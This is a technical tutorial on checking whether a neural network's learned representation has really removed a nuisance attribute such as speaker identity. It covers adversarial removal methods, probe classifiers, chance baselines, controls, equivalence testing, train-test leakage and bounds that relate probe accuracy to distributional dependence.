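# Testing whether a learned representation has removed a nuisance attribute

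## Representations, nuisance attributes and the meaning of chance

In machine learning, a representation is the vector of numbers that a trained encoder computes from an input. The encoder is the first part of a neural network, and it passes the representation to a predictor, which produces the answer. Researchers often want to keep some information out of the representation, such as the lighting of a photograph when the network should recognise the face in it. They call a representation invariant to an attribute when it carries no information about that attribute. To check for invariance, they usually freeze the encoder and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the representation. If the probe does no better than a guess made without the representation, they conclude that the attribute has been removed.

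In a speech recogniser, the input $x$ is a recording, the target $y$ is the words spoken in it, and an encoder turns $x$ into a representation $r$. The recording also reveals who is speaking, and a recogniser that relies on the voices in its training data may do badly on other voices. Speaker identity is the nuisance attribute $z$, a property of the input that $r$ should not carry, and each speaker is one nuisance value. In other applications, the nuisance attribute can be the angle of a rotated digit or the hospital that made a scan.

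### Invariance and the chance level

Invariance in the strict sense is statistical independence of $r$ and $z$. For every pair of speakers $a$ and $b$,

$$p(r \mid z=a) = p(r \mid z=b).$$

If one plotted the vectors from all of Anna's recordings and all of Ben's, the two clouds of points would have the same shape and density. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) designed an encoder to meet this condition. It assigned each person, with some probability, to one of a fixed set of prototypes, and training pushed the probability of being assigned to each prototype to be the same for members of a protected group as for everyone else.

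If $r$ is independent of the speaker, $p(r \mid z)$ is the same for all speakers, and Bayes' rule gives $p(z \mid r) = p(r \mid z)\,p(z)/p(r) = p(z)$. Seeing $r$ then doesn't change the probability of each speaker, so a probe's best guess is always the most common speaker. The accuracy of that guess is the chance level. With $k$ equally common values it is $1/k$, so 10% for ten speakers with equal numbers of recordings. If one of the ten made 40% of the recordings, chance is 40%, because a probe can reach that accuracy by always guessing that speaker. Leakage is any predictability above the chance level.

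A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015), Louizos, Swersky and colleagues trained an encoder on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. If the directions are equally common, chance accuracy at predicting the lighting direction is 20%. The paper reported as a success that accuracy fell from 96% to about 50% (43.5% with one probe and 56.5% with another), but this is still well above chance, so the representation retained a good deal of information about the lighting.

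Independence is also a claim about a particular distribution of data. A representation that is independent of speaker identity across the speakers in a training set may not be independent of it for new speakers.

### Attributes that correlate with the target

*Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) separates nuisance factors, which are independent of the target, from biasing factors, which correlate with it. If the target is the words spoken, speaker identity is a nuisance factor when all the speakers read the same script. It becomes a biasing factor if one speaker is a cardiologist dictating notes and another is a lawyer, because the voice then helps to predict the words. Other authors use "nuisance" for both kinds of factor. For example, *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) uses it for age and gender in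 credit and income data.

Jaiswal and colleagues aim for a probe accuracy close to random chance for nuisance factors. For biasing factors, they aim for the share of the most common group, which is 67% for age in Adult, a data set of incomes, and 80% for gender in German, a data set of credit ratings. The two baselines differ because of how evenly the values occur, not because of correlation with the target. A biasing attribute with two groups of equal size would have a chance level of 50%.

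Correlation does change what counts as a good representation, because a second definition, conditional invariance, now differs from the first. Conditional invariance means that $r$ and $z$ are independent given $y$, so among recordings of the same word, $r$ carries no information about the speaker. In the invented counts below, Anna says "yes" in 80 of her 100 recordings and Ben says it in 20 of his. Two encoders each reduce a recording to a single digit, 1 or 0.

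| Speaker | Word | Recordings | Word code (1 / 0) | Balanced code (1 / 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | 80 | 80 / 0 | 50 / 30 |
| Anna | no | 20 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| Ben | yes | 20 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Ben | no | 80 | 0 / 80 | 30 / 50 |

The word code records only which word was spoken. It is conditionally invariant because every "yes" gets a 1, whoever says it. But it is not invariant, because Anna made 80 of the 100 recordings with code 1 and Ben made 80 of the 100 with code 0. A probe can therefore predict the speaker from the code with 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

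The balanced code gives each speaker fifty 1s and fifty 0s, so it is invariant and the probe's accuracy stays at 50%. But the recogniser's accuracy falls to 70%, because its best guess at the word is now right for only 140 of the 200 recordings. No invariant code can do better on these counts. The balanced code also loses conditional invariance, because a "yes" with code 0 can only be Anna's.

A cleverer code would not help. Under conditional invariance the distribution of $r$ is $0.8\,p(r \mid \text{yes}) + 0.2\,p(r \mid \text{no})$ for Anna and $0.2\,p(r \mid \text{yes}) + 0.8\,p(r \mid \text{no})$ for Ben. Invariance makes these two equal, which leaves

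$$0.6\,\big[p(r \mid \text{yes}) - p(r \mid \text{no})\big] = 0.$$

The code then has the same distribution for both words and is useless for recognising them. (With a larger vocabulary some information can survive, for instance about a word that both speakers use equally often.)

Fairness research makes the same distinction between demographic parity, which requires an equal rate of favourable decisions in every group, and equalized odds, which requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) connects these criteria to different training objectives. The ordinary probe test measures only the kind of independence that demographic parity requires. It would show heavy leakage from the word code, even though that code contains nothing except the word. Testing conditional invariance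 requires running the probe separately on the recordings of each word, or giving it the word as a second input.

### Why people remove attributes

One reason to remove a nuisance attribute is to make a network robust to varied inputs. Data augmentation is a common way to achieve this robustness. It adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated images. Jaiswal and colleagues describe this as robustness by inclusion, since the network learns to connect every variation it has seen with the right answer. They expect removing the attribute, which they call exclusion, to also work for variations missing from the training data.

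Fairness is a different reason to remove an attribute. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party that converts people's records into representations, and a vendor that may build classifiers only on those representations. If $r$ is independent of group membership, then so is anything computed from $r$ alone, and the vendor cannot produce different average decisions for the groups even on purpose. Privacy is a similar case. If a phone sends $r$ to a server instead of the recording, nobody who obtains $r$ should be able to work out who spoke.

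I think it matters which of these someone has in mind.

Leakage harms robustness only if the recogniser's own predictor uses it. Fairness and privacy set a much harder standard to meet, because anyone might later train a classifier on $r$ that uses the leaked information.

### How removal works

The best-known method is adversarial training. Alongside the encoder and the predictor it trains a third network, the training adversary, which learns to predict $z$ from $r$ while the encoder learns to make it fail. Xie and colleagues wrote the objective for an attribute with any number of values. With $E$ for the encoder, $M$ for the predictor and $D$ for the adversary, it is

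$$\min_{E,M}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_M(y \mid r) + \gamma \log q_D(z \mid r)\big].$$

Here $q_M$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct words, and $q_D$ is the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct speaker. The first term falls as the predictor improves. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the second term, which increases as the adversary improves, and adjusts $E$ to lower it. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term.

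Xie and colleagues show that, for a fixed encoder, the best possible adversary outputs the true $p(z \mid r)$. With this adversary, the encoder minimises $H(y \mid r) - \gamma H(z \mid r)$, where $H$ is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains once $r$ is known. $H(z \mid r)$ is at most $H(z)$, and equals it exactly when $r$ and $z$ are independent. If the attribute is irrelevant to the target, both terms can reach their best values, whatever the value of $\gamma$. If the two correlate, the terms conflict and $\gamma$ sets the trade-off, as with the word code and the balanced code. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. An adversary used in real training is weaker than the ideal one, so it may fail to predict $z$ even when $r$ still contains information about it.

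Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to train all three networks at once. They placed a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass the layer hands $r$ on unchanged. On the backward pass, when training works out how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by a negative constant before it reaches the encoder. The encoder's weights $\theta_E$ therefore follow

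$$\theta_E \leftarrow \theta_E - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_E} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_z}{\partial \theta_E}\right),$$

where $L_y$ and $L_z$ are the losses of the predictor and the adversary, $\mu$ is the step size and $\lambda$ plays the role of $\gamma$. The adversary's own weights take ordinary steps and get better at naming the speaker. Without the minus sign in front of $\lambda$, the encoder would move the speakers further apart to help it. Some researchers take turns instead: Jaiswal and colleagues updated their adversaries five times for every update of the other networks.

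Distribution matching does without an adversary and penalises differences between the distributions of $r$ directly. Louizos and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, which passes the representations through a set of feature functions $\psi$ and compares the averages for two nuisance values:

$$\left\| \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i} \psi(r_i) - \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{j} \psi(r'_j) \right\|^2.$$

For a suitable choice of $\psi$ and unlimited data, this quantity is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Louizos and colleagues added it to a model whose design already favoured independence, because information about $z$ could still leak into the representation when $z$ correlated with $y$. When $z$ has more than two values, they compare each value with the pooled data, so a thousand speakers require a thousand comparisons. This weakens the objection by Xie and colleagues that such measures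 compare values in pairs, and that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values, reaching 499,500 for a thousand speakers.

Another approach splits the representation in two. In the model of Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, the predictor receives only the first part, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the second part and a noisy copy of the first. The noise makes the first part unreliable for reconstruction, so details that do not help prediction tend to move to the second. Two adversaries, each trained to predict one part from the other, discourage overlap. Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, pursued the same separation with explicit limits on the information in each part. Neither method needs nuisance labels in training, which helps when nobody has recorded who was speaking. Without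 labels, however, they cannot remove a biasing attribute, because the attribute helps prediction and nothing in the data marks it as unwanted.

Finally, projection changes the encoder's output without changing the encoder. The method fits a linear classifier to predict the speaker, takes the unit vector $w$ along which the classifier separates the speakers, and replaces $r$ with $r - (w \cdot r)\,w$, which removes the component of $r$ along $w$. It then fits a new classifier to the result and repeats the process until linear classifiers can no longer tell the speakers apart.

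### Where the probe test comes from

The practice of inferring invariance from a classifier's failure to predict an attribute comes partly from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one source of data and must work on another. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trace it to Ben-David and colleagues, who in 2006 proposed training a classifier to tell the two sources apart and converting its error rate $\epsilon$ into a distance, $2(1-2\epsilon)$. The distance is 0 when the classifier is wrong half the time and 2 when it is never wrong. Ganin and Lempitsky later made such a classifier part of the model's training. The practice also comes from fairness research, where Zemel and colleagues sought a representation that does not reveal group membership. By 2015 Louizos and colleagues were running the test much as researchers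 do now. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) and a nonlinear one (a random forest) to predict the attribute from the representation, and compared both with chance. Xie and colleagues used a logistic regression and compared it with the share of the most common label. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Sentiment Analysis*, call the measure identifiability and credit it to Zemel and colleagues and to Xie and colleagues, but note that the field had reached no consensus on how to measure invariance.

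## How a probe test is run and read

Most papers describe the probe test in a sentence or two. Jaiswal and colleagues, for example, trained a two-layer neural network to predict $z$ from the representation once the encoder had finished training. They report its accuracy next to the model's accuracy on the target. Running such a test involves many choices, several of which can make an encoder look invariant when it isn't.

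### The procedure

Suppose the inputs are images of handwritten digits, each rotated to one of five equally common angles, and the encoder should have discarded the angle. The tester freezes the encoder, sets aside any adversary used in training, and passes each image through the encoder, storing the output vector $r$ with the image's angle as its label. Predicting the angle from $r$ is then an ordinary classification problem.

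The stored vector should be exactly what the predictor receives, a condition that is easy to miss. Mizuno and Nakashika (2026), in *Contrastive Learning with Variational Regularization for Multi-Session EEG-to-Speech Decoding*, trained a network to use scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) to reconstruct the speech a person was hearing. Their nuisance attribute was the recording session. The encoder produces one vector per time step. The decoder uses the whole sequence, but the probe received only the average over time. If the order of the vectors carried information about the session that averaging removed, the decoder could use that information but the probe could not detect it.

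Next, the tester splits the vectors into training, validation and test sets, each containing all five angles. It is better if the vectors come from images that were not used to train the encoder, because an encoder may represent its training images differently from new ones.

The two-layer probe computes

$$q(z \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 r + b_1) + b_2\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the softmax turns five scores into five probabilities. Training starts from random weights and adjusts $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to raise the probability of the correct angle. A linear probe leaves out the inner layer.

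The tester uses the validation set to choose the width of the inner layer, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and when to stop training, trying several combinations and keeping the one with the highest validation accuracy. Careless tuning can make the result of an invariance test look better, because a badly tuned probe scores close to chance and the encoder then appears to have removed the attribute. In most of machine learning, careless tuning makes the result worse, which gives the researcher a reason to try again. Jaiswal and colleagues give the number of layers in their probe, but not how they tuned it or divided its data. Mizuno and Nakashika used a linear support vector machine and report a single value for its penalty.

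The tester scores the probe on the test set only after choosing the probe, and only once. Picking the best of twenty probes by test accuracy would usually give a score above chance even if $r$ contained nothing about the angle, because at least one of the twenty would probably score above chance by luck.

### Reference points

An accuracy of 0.24, where chance is 0.20, can mean either that little information about the angle remains in the representation or that the probe could not recognise angles in the first place. To find out which, the tester runs the same probe on other inputs.

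The probe should score well above chance on the raw pixels. If it fails there too, its failure on $r$ is no evidence that the encoder removed anything. Text must first be converted to numbers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses weighted counts of strings of three to five characters. A probe trained on these counts shows how much can be predicted from the wording alone, without the language model's hidden states. The raw input is an imperfect reference because a deep network can expose an attribute that a small probe cannot find in pixels. A probe may therefore do better on $r$ than on $x$, even though $r$ contains no information that $x$ lacks.

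An untreated encoder, which has the same architecture and training data but is trained only to predict the target, is usually a more informative baseline than chance. The difference between its probe accuracy and the treated encoder's is the effect of the method. For lighting direction in photographs of faces, Jaiswal and colleagues obtained a probe accuracy of 0.60 from an untreated encoder and 0.24 from their own, with chance at 0.20.

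An encoder with random weights shows how much information the architecture passes along without any training. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) included one among its controls for EEG encoders. It reports AUROC, which for two classes is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When the probe had to separate healthy, mildly impaired and demented patients, the encoder REVE scored 0.570 after pretraining and 0.667 with random weights. A nuisance attribute can therefore be readable even if the encoder did not learn to represent it.

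As a negative control, the tester shuffles the labels and retrains the probe. Accuracy should then be at chance, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the data or the code. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* shuffles the training labels and leaves the hidden states and the test labels unchanged. Zare tested whether a probe could identify which data set an EEG recording came from. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five encoders but averaged between 0.488 and 0.506 with shuffled labels, so the fitting procedure did not produce the perfect score.

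For the positive control, the tester writes the attribute into the representation by appending five numbers to $r$, a 1 for the image's angle and a 0 for each of the others. The probe should then reach an accuracy near 1. In *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, Pan (2026) ran both controls on a five-valued attribute in particle-physics data and got 0.200 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with the appended code. This rules out a broken probe, but an appended code is about the easiest signal to find, and the same probe may still miss a faint trace spread over hundreds of dimensions. A harder version would gradually weaken the added signal until the probe stopped finding it. Split representations provide a more natural positive control, since the nuisance attribute should be in the discarded part. Jaiswal and colleagues' probe identified the lighting from that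 part with an accuracy of 0.89.

### Whether a score differs from chance

A probe that only guesses will not score exactly 0.20 on every test set. If the chance level is $c$ and the $n$ test samples are independent, its accuracy varies with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

With $c = 0.2$ and 100 samples, the standard error is 0.04, so an accuracy of 0.24 is one standard error above chance. With 500 samples, the standard error is about 0.018, and the same accuracy is 2.2 standard errors above chance. A binomial test gives exact probabilities. A guessing probe gets 24 or more out of 100 right 19% of the time, but gets 120 or more out of 500 right only about 1.6% of the time. An accuracy of 0.24 is therefore compatible with invariance at 100 samples but fairly good evidence of leakage at 500.

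This calculation is one-sided because leakage raises accuracy. The other tail is still worth checking, since accuracy far below chance is usually a sign of a fault in the data.

A permutation test builds its own picture of chance by repeating the shuffled-label control many times. If $b$ of $K$ shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{K+1}.$$

The method also works with unequal class sizes, and with measures such as the AUROC for which the binomial formula does not hold. However, the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested 21 layers of a language model this way and corrected for the number of tests, which multiplies the smallest possible p-value by 21. With 100 shuffles, the corrected p-value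 could not fall below about 0.21, so no layer could reach significance, whatever the data.

Yen also found that scores can spread around chance much more widely than people expect. These probes were trained on one data set and applied to another without retraining, to see whether they detected the same thing there. For comparison, Yen scored 1,000 random directions, each of which ranks samples by their position along an arbitrary line through the space. On a contrast of 170 samples, the random directions' AUROCs in the last layer centred on 0.5, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. On such data, an AUROC of 0.9 from a transferred probe would be very weak evidence that it had detected the same thing.

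### Why a failure to beat chance is not equivalence

Researchers studying invariance usually want to conclude that a probe's accuracy is at chance, but a large p-value doesn't support that conclusion. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), on whether a compressed model performs as well as the original, points out that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference. By a rule used in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the smallest effect that a test detects 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. For 100 digits at five angles, this is 0.11 above the chance accuracy of 0.20, so the test would reliably detect only a probe with a true accuracy of about 0.31 or higher. Testing on fewer images raises this threshold, so a researcher could make a representation appear invariant by using a small test set.

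The remedy is to decide beforehand how much leakage would be negligible, and then show that the true accuracy is within that margin of chance. The standard procedure is TOST (two one-sided tests). One test must reject the hypothesis that accuracy is at or above the upper limit, and the other that it is at or below the lower limit. When each test uses a 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

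*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, uses three verdicts: equivalent if the interval lies inside the margin, different if it lies completely outside, and inconclusive otherwise. The invented results below illustrate these verdicts for the five angles, with a margin of 0.05 on either side of 0.20.

| Test samples | Accuracy | One-sided binomial p | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
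| 100 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.134–0.266 | inconclusive |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.170–0.310 | inconclusive |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.016 | 0.209–0.271 | inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.179–0.221 | equivalent |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | < 0.001 | 0.276–0.324 | different |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.007 | 0.203–0.217 | equivalent |

Papers tend to report results like the top row as invariance. Accuracy there equals chance exactly, but 100 samples are too few to rule out a true accuracy of 0.26. The bottom row shows real leakage, with a small p-value, but well under the amount the tester had agreed to tolerate.

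Smaller margins require more samples. If the true accuracy is exactly 0.20, it takes about 550 independent samples to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.05, and about 3,400 for a margin of 0.02. How small the margin needs to be depends on the reason for removing the attribute. Privacy requires a small margin, because someone with many recordings of the same speaker can combine the little information that each one leaks.

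Even if nobody fixed a margin in advance, the interval still shows how large an effect the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports this bound as the smallest margin each interval would have satisfied, and does not treat it as a finding of equivalence. For one replication with 33 observations, the estimated effect was only −0.08 standard deviations but the bound was 0.43, so the study calls that result inconclusive instead of null.

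Mizuno and Nakashika's session test shows why the distinction matters. One person listened to 1,353 Japanese utterances three times each, over 45 recording sessions. The researchers trained the encoder with a contrastive objective, which draws together its representations of recordings from different sessions in which the person heard the same utterance. They then trained the probe on 3,195 recordings and tested it on 432, with a chance level of 1/45, or 2.2%. Without the contrastive objective, the probe identified the session correctly in 23% to 25% of cases. With it, accuracy was 2.08% for the proposed method, and 2.78% and 3.01% for two variants. None of the three differed significantly from chance in a two-sided binomial test ($p = 1.00$ for the proposed method). The researchers took this as confirmation that the representation was invariant to the session.

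The p-value is 1.00 because the probe got 9 of 432 answers right (2.08%), the most likely number for a probe that is guessing. Every other number is less likely, so the test counts all of them as at least as extreme. This does not prove that the attribute has been removed. If the true accuracy were 3.3%, about one and a half times chance, an exact test on 432 recordings would still miss the difference about 63% of the time. The Wilson method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives a 90% interval from 1.2% to 3.5%. For the variant with 13 correct answers, the upper end is 4.7%, about twice chance.

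The fall from around 25% is still far too large to be sampling error. The high score without the contrastive objective also shows that the probe can recognise sessions when the information is there. The paper concludes, more cautiously, that the results support a reduction in session-specific information, and the data do show this. They don't show whether the remaining information is negligible, because no one set a margin for what would count as negligible.

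### Near-copies on both sides of the split

The binomial formula assumes that test samples are independent of one another and of the training samples. Many data sets break this assumption because they contain several versions of the same item.

Yen trained probes to detect whether a text contradicted what a language model had memorised. Each example came in two versions, one containing the correct answer and one containing a wrong answer, with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. In one layer, the probe's accuracy was 0.244, well below the chance level of 0.5, because the training sample most similar to each test sample was often its other version, which had the opposite label. When Yen kept both versions of each example in the same set, accuracy in that layer rose to 0.56.

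*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) documents the same effect in the UCR archive, a standard collection of time-series data. In the Strawberry data set, some test series had exact copies in the training set, but with conflicting labels. A classifier got 98.6% of the other test series right and none of the copied ones. More often, the labels match and the copies raise the score. In the Crop data set, accuracy was 99.2% on copied series and 72.2% on the rest.

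When versions of the same recording or image appear in both the training and test sets, they can bias an invariance test in either direction, depending on the attribute. Clips cut from one recording share a speaker, a microphone and a room, so a probe can identify the speaker by recognising the recording, which looks like leakage of the speaker's voice. Rotated digits have the opposite effect, because the versions of one image all have different angles. Suppose a perfectly invariant encoder gives all five versions of an image the same vector. If four are in the training set and the fifth is in the test set, a probe that memorises its training data will predict one of the other four angles and always be wrong, so its accuracy will be 0 instead of the 0.20 expected by chance. If the encoder leaks a little, the leakage raises accuracy while the copies lower it, and the two effects can cancel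 near 0.20, making the encoder look perfectly invariant.

To prevent this, the tester splits by source item, so that all versions of an image go to the same set. Mizuno and Nakashika did this with their three recordings of each text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a random split had inflated earlier results because several rows came from the same question. It describes splitting by question instead, with a check in the code.

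The same grouping matters for the sampling error. Five hundred test vectors made from 100 digits at five angles may provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated digits would. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* therefore draws whole questions at random, with replacement, and recomputes the score many times to measure how much it varies. This bootstrap accounts for the grouping, whereas the binomial formula would usually give an interval that is too narrow. The EEG study's 432 test recordings are three recordings each of 144 utterances, and its binomial test treated them as independent.

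### When the nuisance attribute correlates with the target

A clean split doesn't help if the probe can predict the nuisance attribute from the target, as with the word code in the example of Anna and Ben. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested this on representations known to lack an attribute. When the attribute was unrelated to the target, the probe scored about 50%, as it should. Its accuracy rose as the correlation between the attribute and the target grew.

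Shuffling the speaker labels will not expose the problem, because it breaks their link to the word as well as to the voice. The control therefore falls to chance whichever one the probe relied on. Zare's perfect score for recognising EEG data sets is ambiguous in the same way. The data sets differed in equipment, patients and diagnoses, and Zare claims only that a recording's data set can be identified from the encoders' output and does not say which difference is responsible.

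Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how far probes rely on a correlated attribute. In one of four settings, linear probes had to judge from a language model's hidden states whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, and in their training data the opinion of the service matched the opinion of the food in 90% of reviews. Klein then used pairs of reviews in which a writer had changed only the opinion of the food. The measure was how far this moved the probe's score for service, as a fraction of the average gap between reviews with good and bad service. Among probes that an equivalence test had found as accurate as the best one, the shift ranged from 0.54 to 0.83 for one language model and from 0.25 to 0.63 for another. (In an invariance test, service would correspond to the speaker and food to the word.)

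Klein shows that accuracy could not have revealed this. Let $T$ be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, let $N$ be 1 for good food and 0 for bad, and take any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The scores $T$ and $T + \alpha N$ both rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1, even though only $T + \alpha N$ changes with the food.

The cause was mostly the probe's own training data. In a setting with product reviews, Klein used a trait that has almost no natural connection with sentiment: whether the reviewer wrote in the first person. Probes still came to rely on this trait when it was correlated with sentiment in the training sample. When Klein resampled the data to remove the correlation, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in three of the four settings. In the restaurant reviews it fell less, to between 0.02 and 0.28 for the first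 language model. There, the directions that separate good from bad food and good from bad service partly coincide in the model's hidden states, which resampling cannot change.

Balancing means giving the probe equally many samples of every combination of target and nuisance value. For Anna's and Ben's recordings, this would mean keeping 20 of each word from each speaker. Each digit of the word code then covers 20 of Anna's recordings and 20 of Ben's, and the probe's accuracy drops from 80% to 50%. The drawback is that 120 of the 200 recordings go unused.

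Matching is an alternative when there are many attributes and there may be too few samples of each combination. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes pairing each skin image that scores high on a feature, such as pigmentation, with the most similar low-scoring image that has the same melanoma label. The study measures similarity on six other features and drops pairs that are too far apart. Because a model produced the feature scores, the study repeated the matching with scores from a second, separately trained model, in case a bias in the first had allowed a control to pass.

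Where researchers can assign the attribute, random assignment is better than either, because it also balances factors nobody measured. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a language model saw test questions in training, includes one such comparison. Other researchers had put a random subset of a test file into a model's training data, so the seen and unseen questions could differ only by chance. In an invariance test, rotating each digit by a random angle provides the same balance.

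Balancing the recordings also changes what the test measures. On the original recordings, a probe cannot tell Anna from Ben using the balanced code from the earlier example. On 20 recordings of each word from each speaker, a probe can identify the speaker from the same code with about 69% accuracy, because the code differs between a "yes" from Anna and a "yes" from Ben. Running the probe on the original recordings suits someone who needs the speakers to be indistinguishable in the data as collected, while the balanced test suits someone who wants to know whether the encoder kept anything about the voice beyond the word.

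## What a probe's accuracy proves about dependence

A probe that beats chance is stronger evidence than a probe that fails to. When a representation is invariant, a probe's best guess is always the commonest value, so no probe beats chance in expectation, however powerful it is. A single probe that does so reliably, on a clean split with enough samples, therefore refutes invariance. (It may have worked out the speaker from the word, as with the word code, but that is still dependence.)

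A single probe at chance shows only that this probe, trained this way, failed to predict the attribute. Another might succeed, so the relevant measure is the performance of the best possible probe.

### The best possible probe

Suppose Anna and Ben made equally many recordings, and let $p_A(r)$ and $p_B(r)$ be the densities of their vectors. For each $r$, the best possible probe names the speaker for whom that vector is more likely. Its accuracy is

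$$A^* = \frac12\int \max\big(p_A(r),\,p_B(r)\big)\,dr.$$

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. Both densities integrate to 1, so

$$A^* = \frac12 + \frac14\int \big|p_A(r)-p_B(r)\big|\,dr = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the integral of $|p_A - p_B|$. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

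Since no probe can beat $A^*$, a true accuracy of $A$ proves that TV is at least $2A-1$. An accuracy of 56% therefore proves a distance of at least 0.12. The vectors for which the probe answers "Anna" form a region that Anna's vectors fall into 12 percentage points more often than Ben's do. A measured accuracy has sampling error, so the tester should put the lower end of its confidence interval into the formula. For 56% on 1,000 independent recordings, the one-sided 95% limit is about 53.4%, which proves a distance of at least about 0.07.

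An accuracy of 50% proves that TV is at least 0, which is true of every representation.

The argument extends to $k$ equally common speakers. The best probe again names the speaker for whom $r$ is most likely, with accuracy

$$A^* = \frac1k\int \max_j\, p_j(r)\,dr.$$

At every $r$, the largest of the $k$ densities is at least as large as their average, and the average integrates to 1, so $A^*$ is at least $1/k$. It equals $1/k$ only if the largest density and the average coincide almost everywhere, which requires all $k$ densities to be the same. So when the attribute's values are equally common, the best possible probe is at chance only if the representation is invariant. But nobody knows whether the probe they trained is close to the best possible one.

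When an attribute has many values, a serious leak can also raise accuracy only slightly above chance. Suppose 99 of 100 equally common speakers produce vectors from one shared distribution, while the vectors of the remaining speaker, Anna, never overlap with theirs. The best probe recognises all of Anna's recordings and one in 99 of the others, so its accuracy is 2% where chance is 1%. Yet anyone with the vectors can pick out Anna every time. In Mizuno and Nakashika's EEG test, one perfectly recognisable session among 45 would raise the best possible accuracy from 2.2% to 4.4%, and the 90% interval for one of their variants extends to 4.7%. Probes that compare two values at a time would reveal such a leak, since a probe comparing Anna with any other speaker would score 100%.

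### When some values are more common

When the attribute's classes are unequal in size, even the best possible probe can score at chance while the representation still leaks information about the attribute. In the invented example below, an encoder reduces each of 1,000 scans to one of two codes, and 800 of the scans come from a city hospital.

| Code | City hospital | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
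| a | 300 | 200 |
| b | 500 | 0 |

Always answering "city" gives chance accuracy, which is exactly 80% here. No probe of any size or kind can do better, because most scans with either code come from the city hospital. But the code and the hospital are still dependent, since every scan with code b came from the city hospital, and code a raises the probability of the rural one from 20% to 40%.

Jaiswal and colleagues test on the German credit data, where the larger gender group also makes up 80% of the people, and they aim for a probe accuracy close to that share. A representation that leaked as much as the two codes would meet this aim.

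Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracies on each nuisance value, solves the problem because its chance level is $1/k$ whatever the shares. A probe that predicts "rural" for code a and "city" for code b correctly classifies all 200 rural scans and 500 of the 800 city scans. Its balanced accuracy is (100% + 62.5%)/2, or about 81%, where chance is 50%. The best balanced accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$ regardless of the shares, and here TV is 0.625.

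The same probe has an ordinary accuracy of only 70%, below the 80% of a probe that ignores the code. A tester who trained several probes and kept the one with the highest ordinary accuracy would therefore discard the informative one. To avoid this, the tester must give each value equal weight when training and selecting the probe, as well as when computing its final accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy can hide more dependence when the attribute's values are more imbalanced. If the more common of two values has share $m$, the best ordinary accuracy can stay at $m$, the same as always guessing that value, even when the total variation distance between the representation's distributions for the two values is as high as $(2m-1)/m$. This maximum is 0.75 for a share of 80% and about 0.99 for a share of 99%, where the two distributions hardly overlap.

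### Measuring leakage in bits

Accuracy takes only the probe's top answer into account. Mutual information also counts changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about $z$ from seeing $r$:

$$I(r;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid r).$$

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines invariance as zero mutual information between the representation and the nuisance, which is equivalent to independence. For the hospital codes, the initial uncertainty about the hospital, $H(z)$, is 0.72 bits. Seeing code a leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty and seeing code b leaves none, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.49 bits and the representation carries roughly 0.24 bits of information about the hospital.

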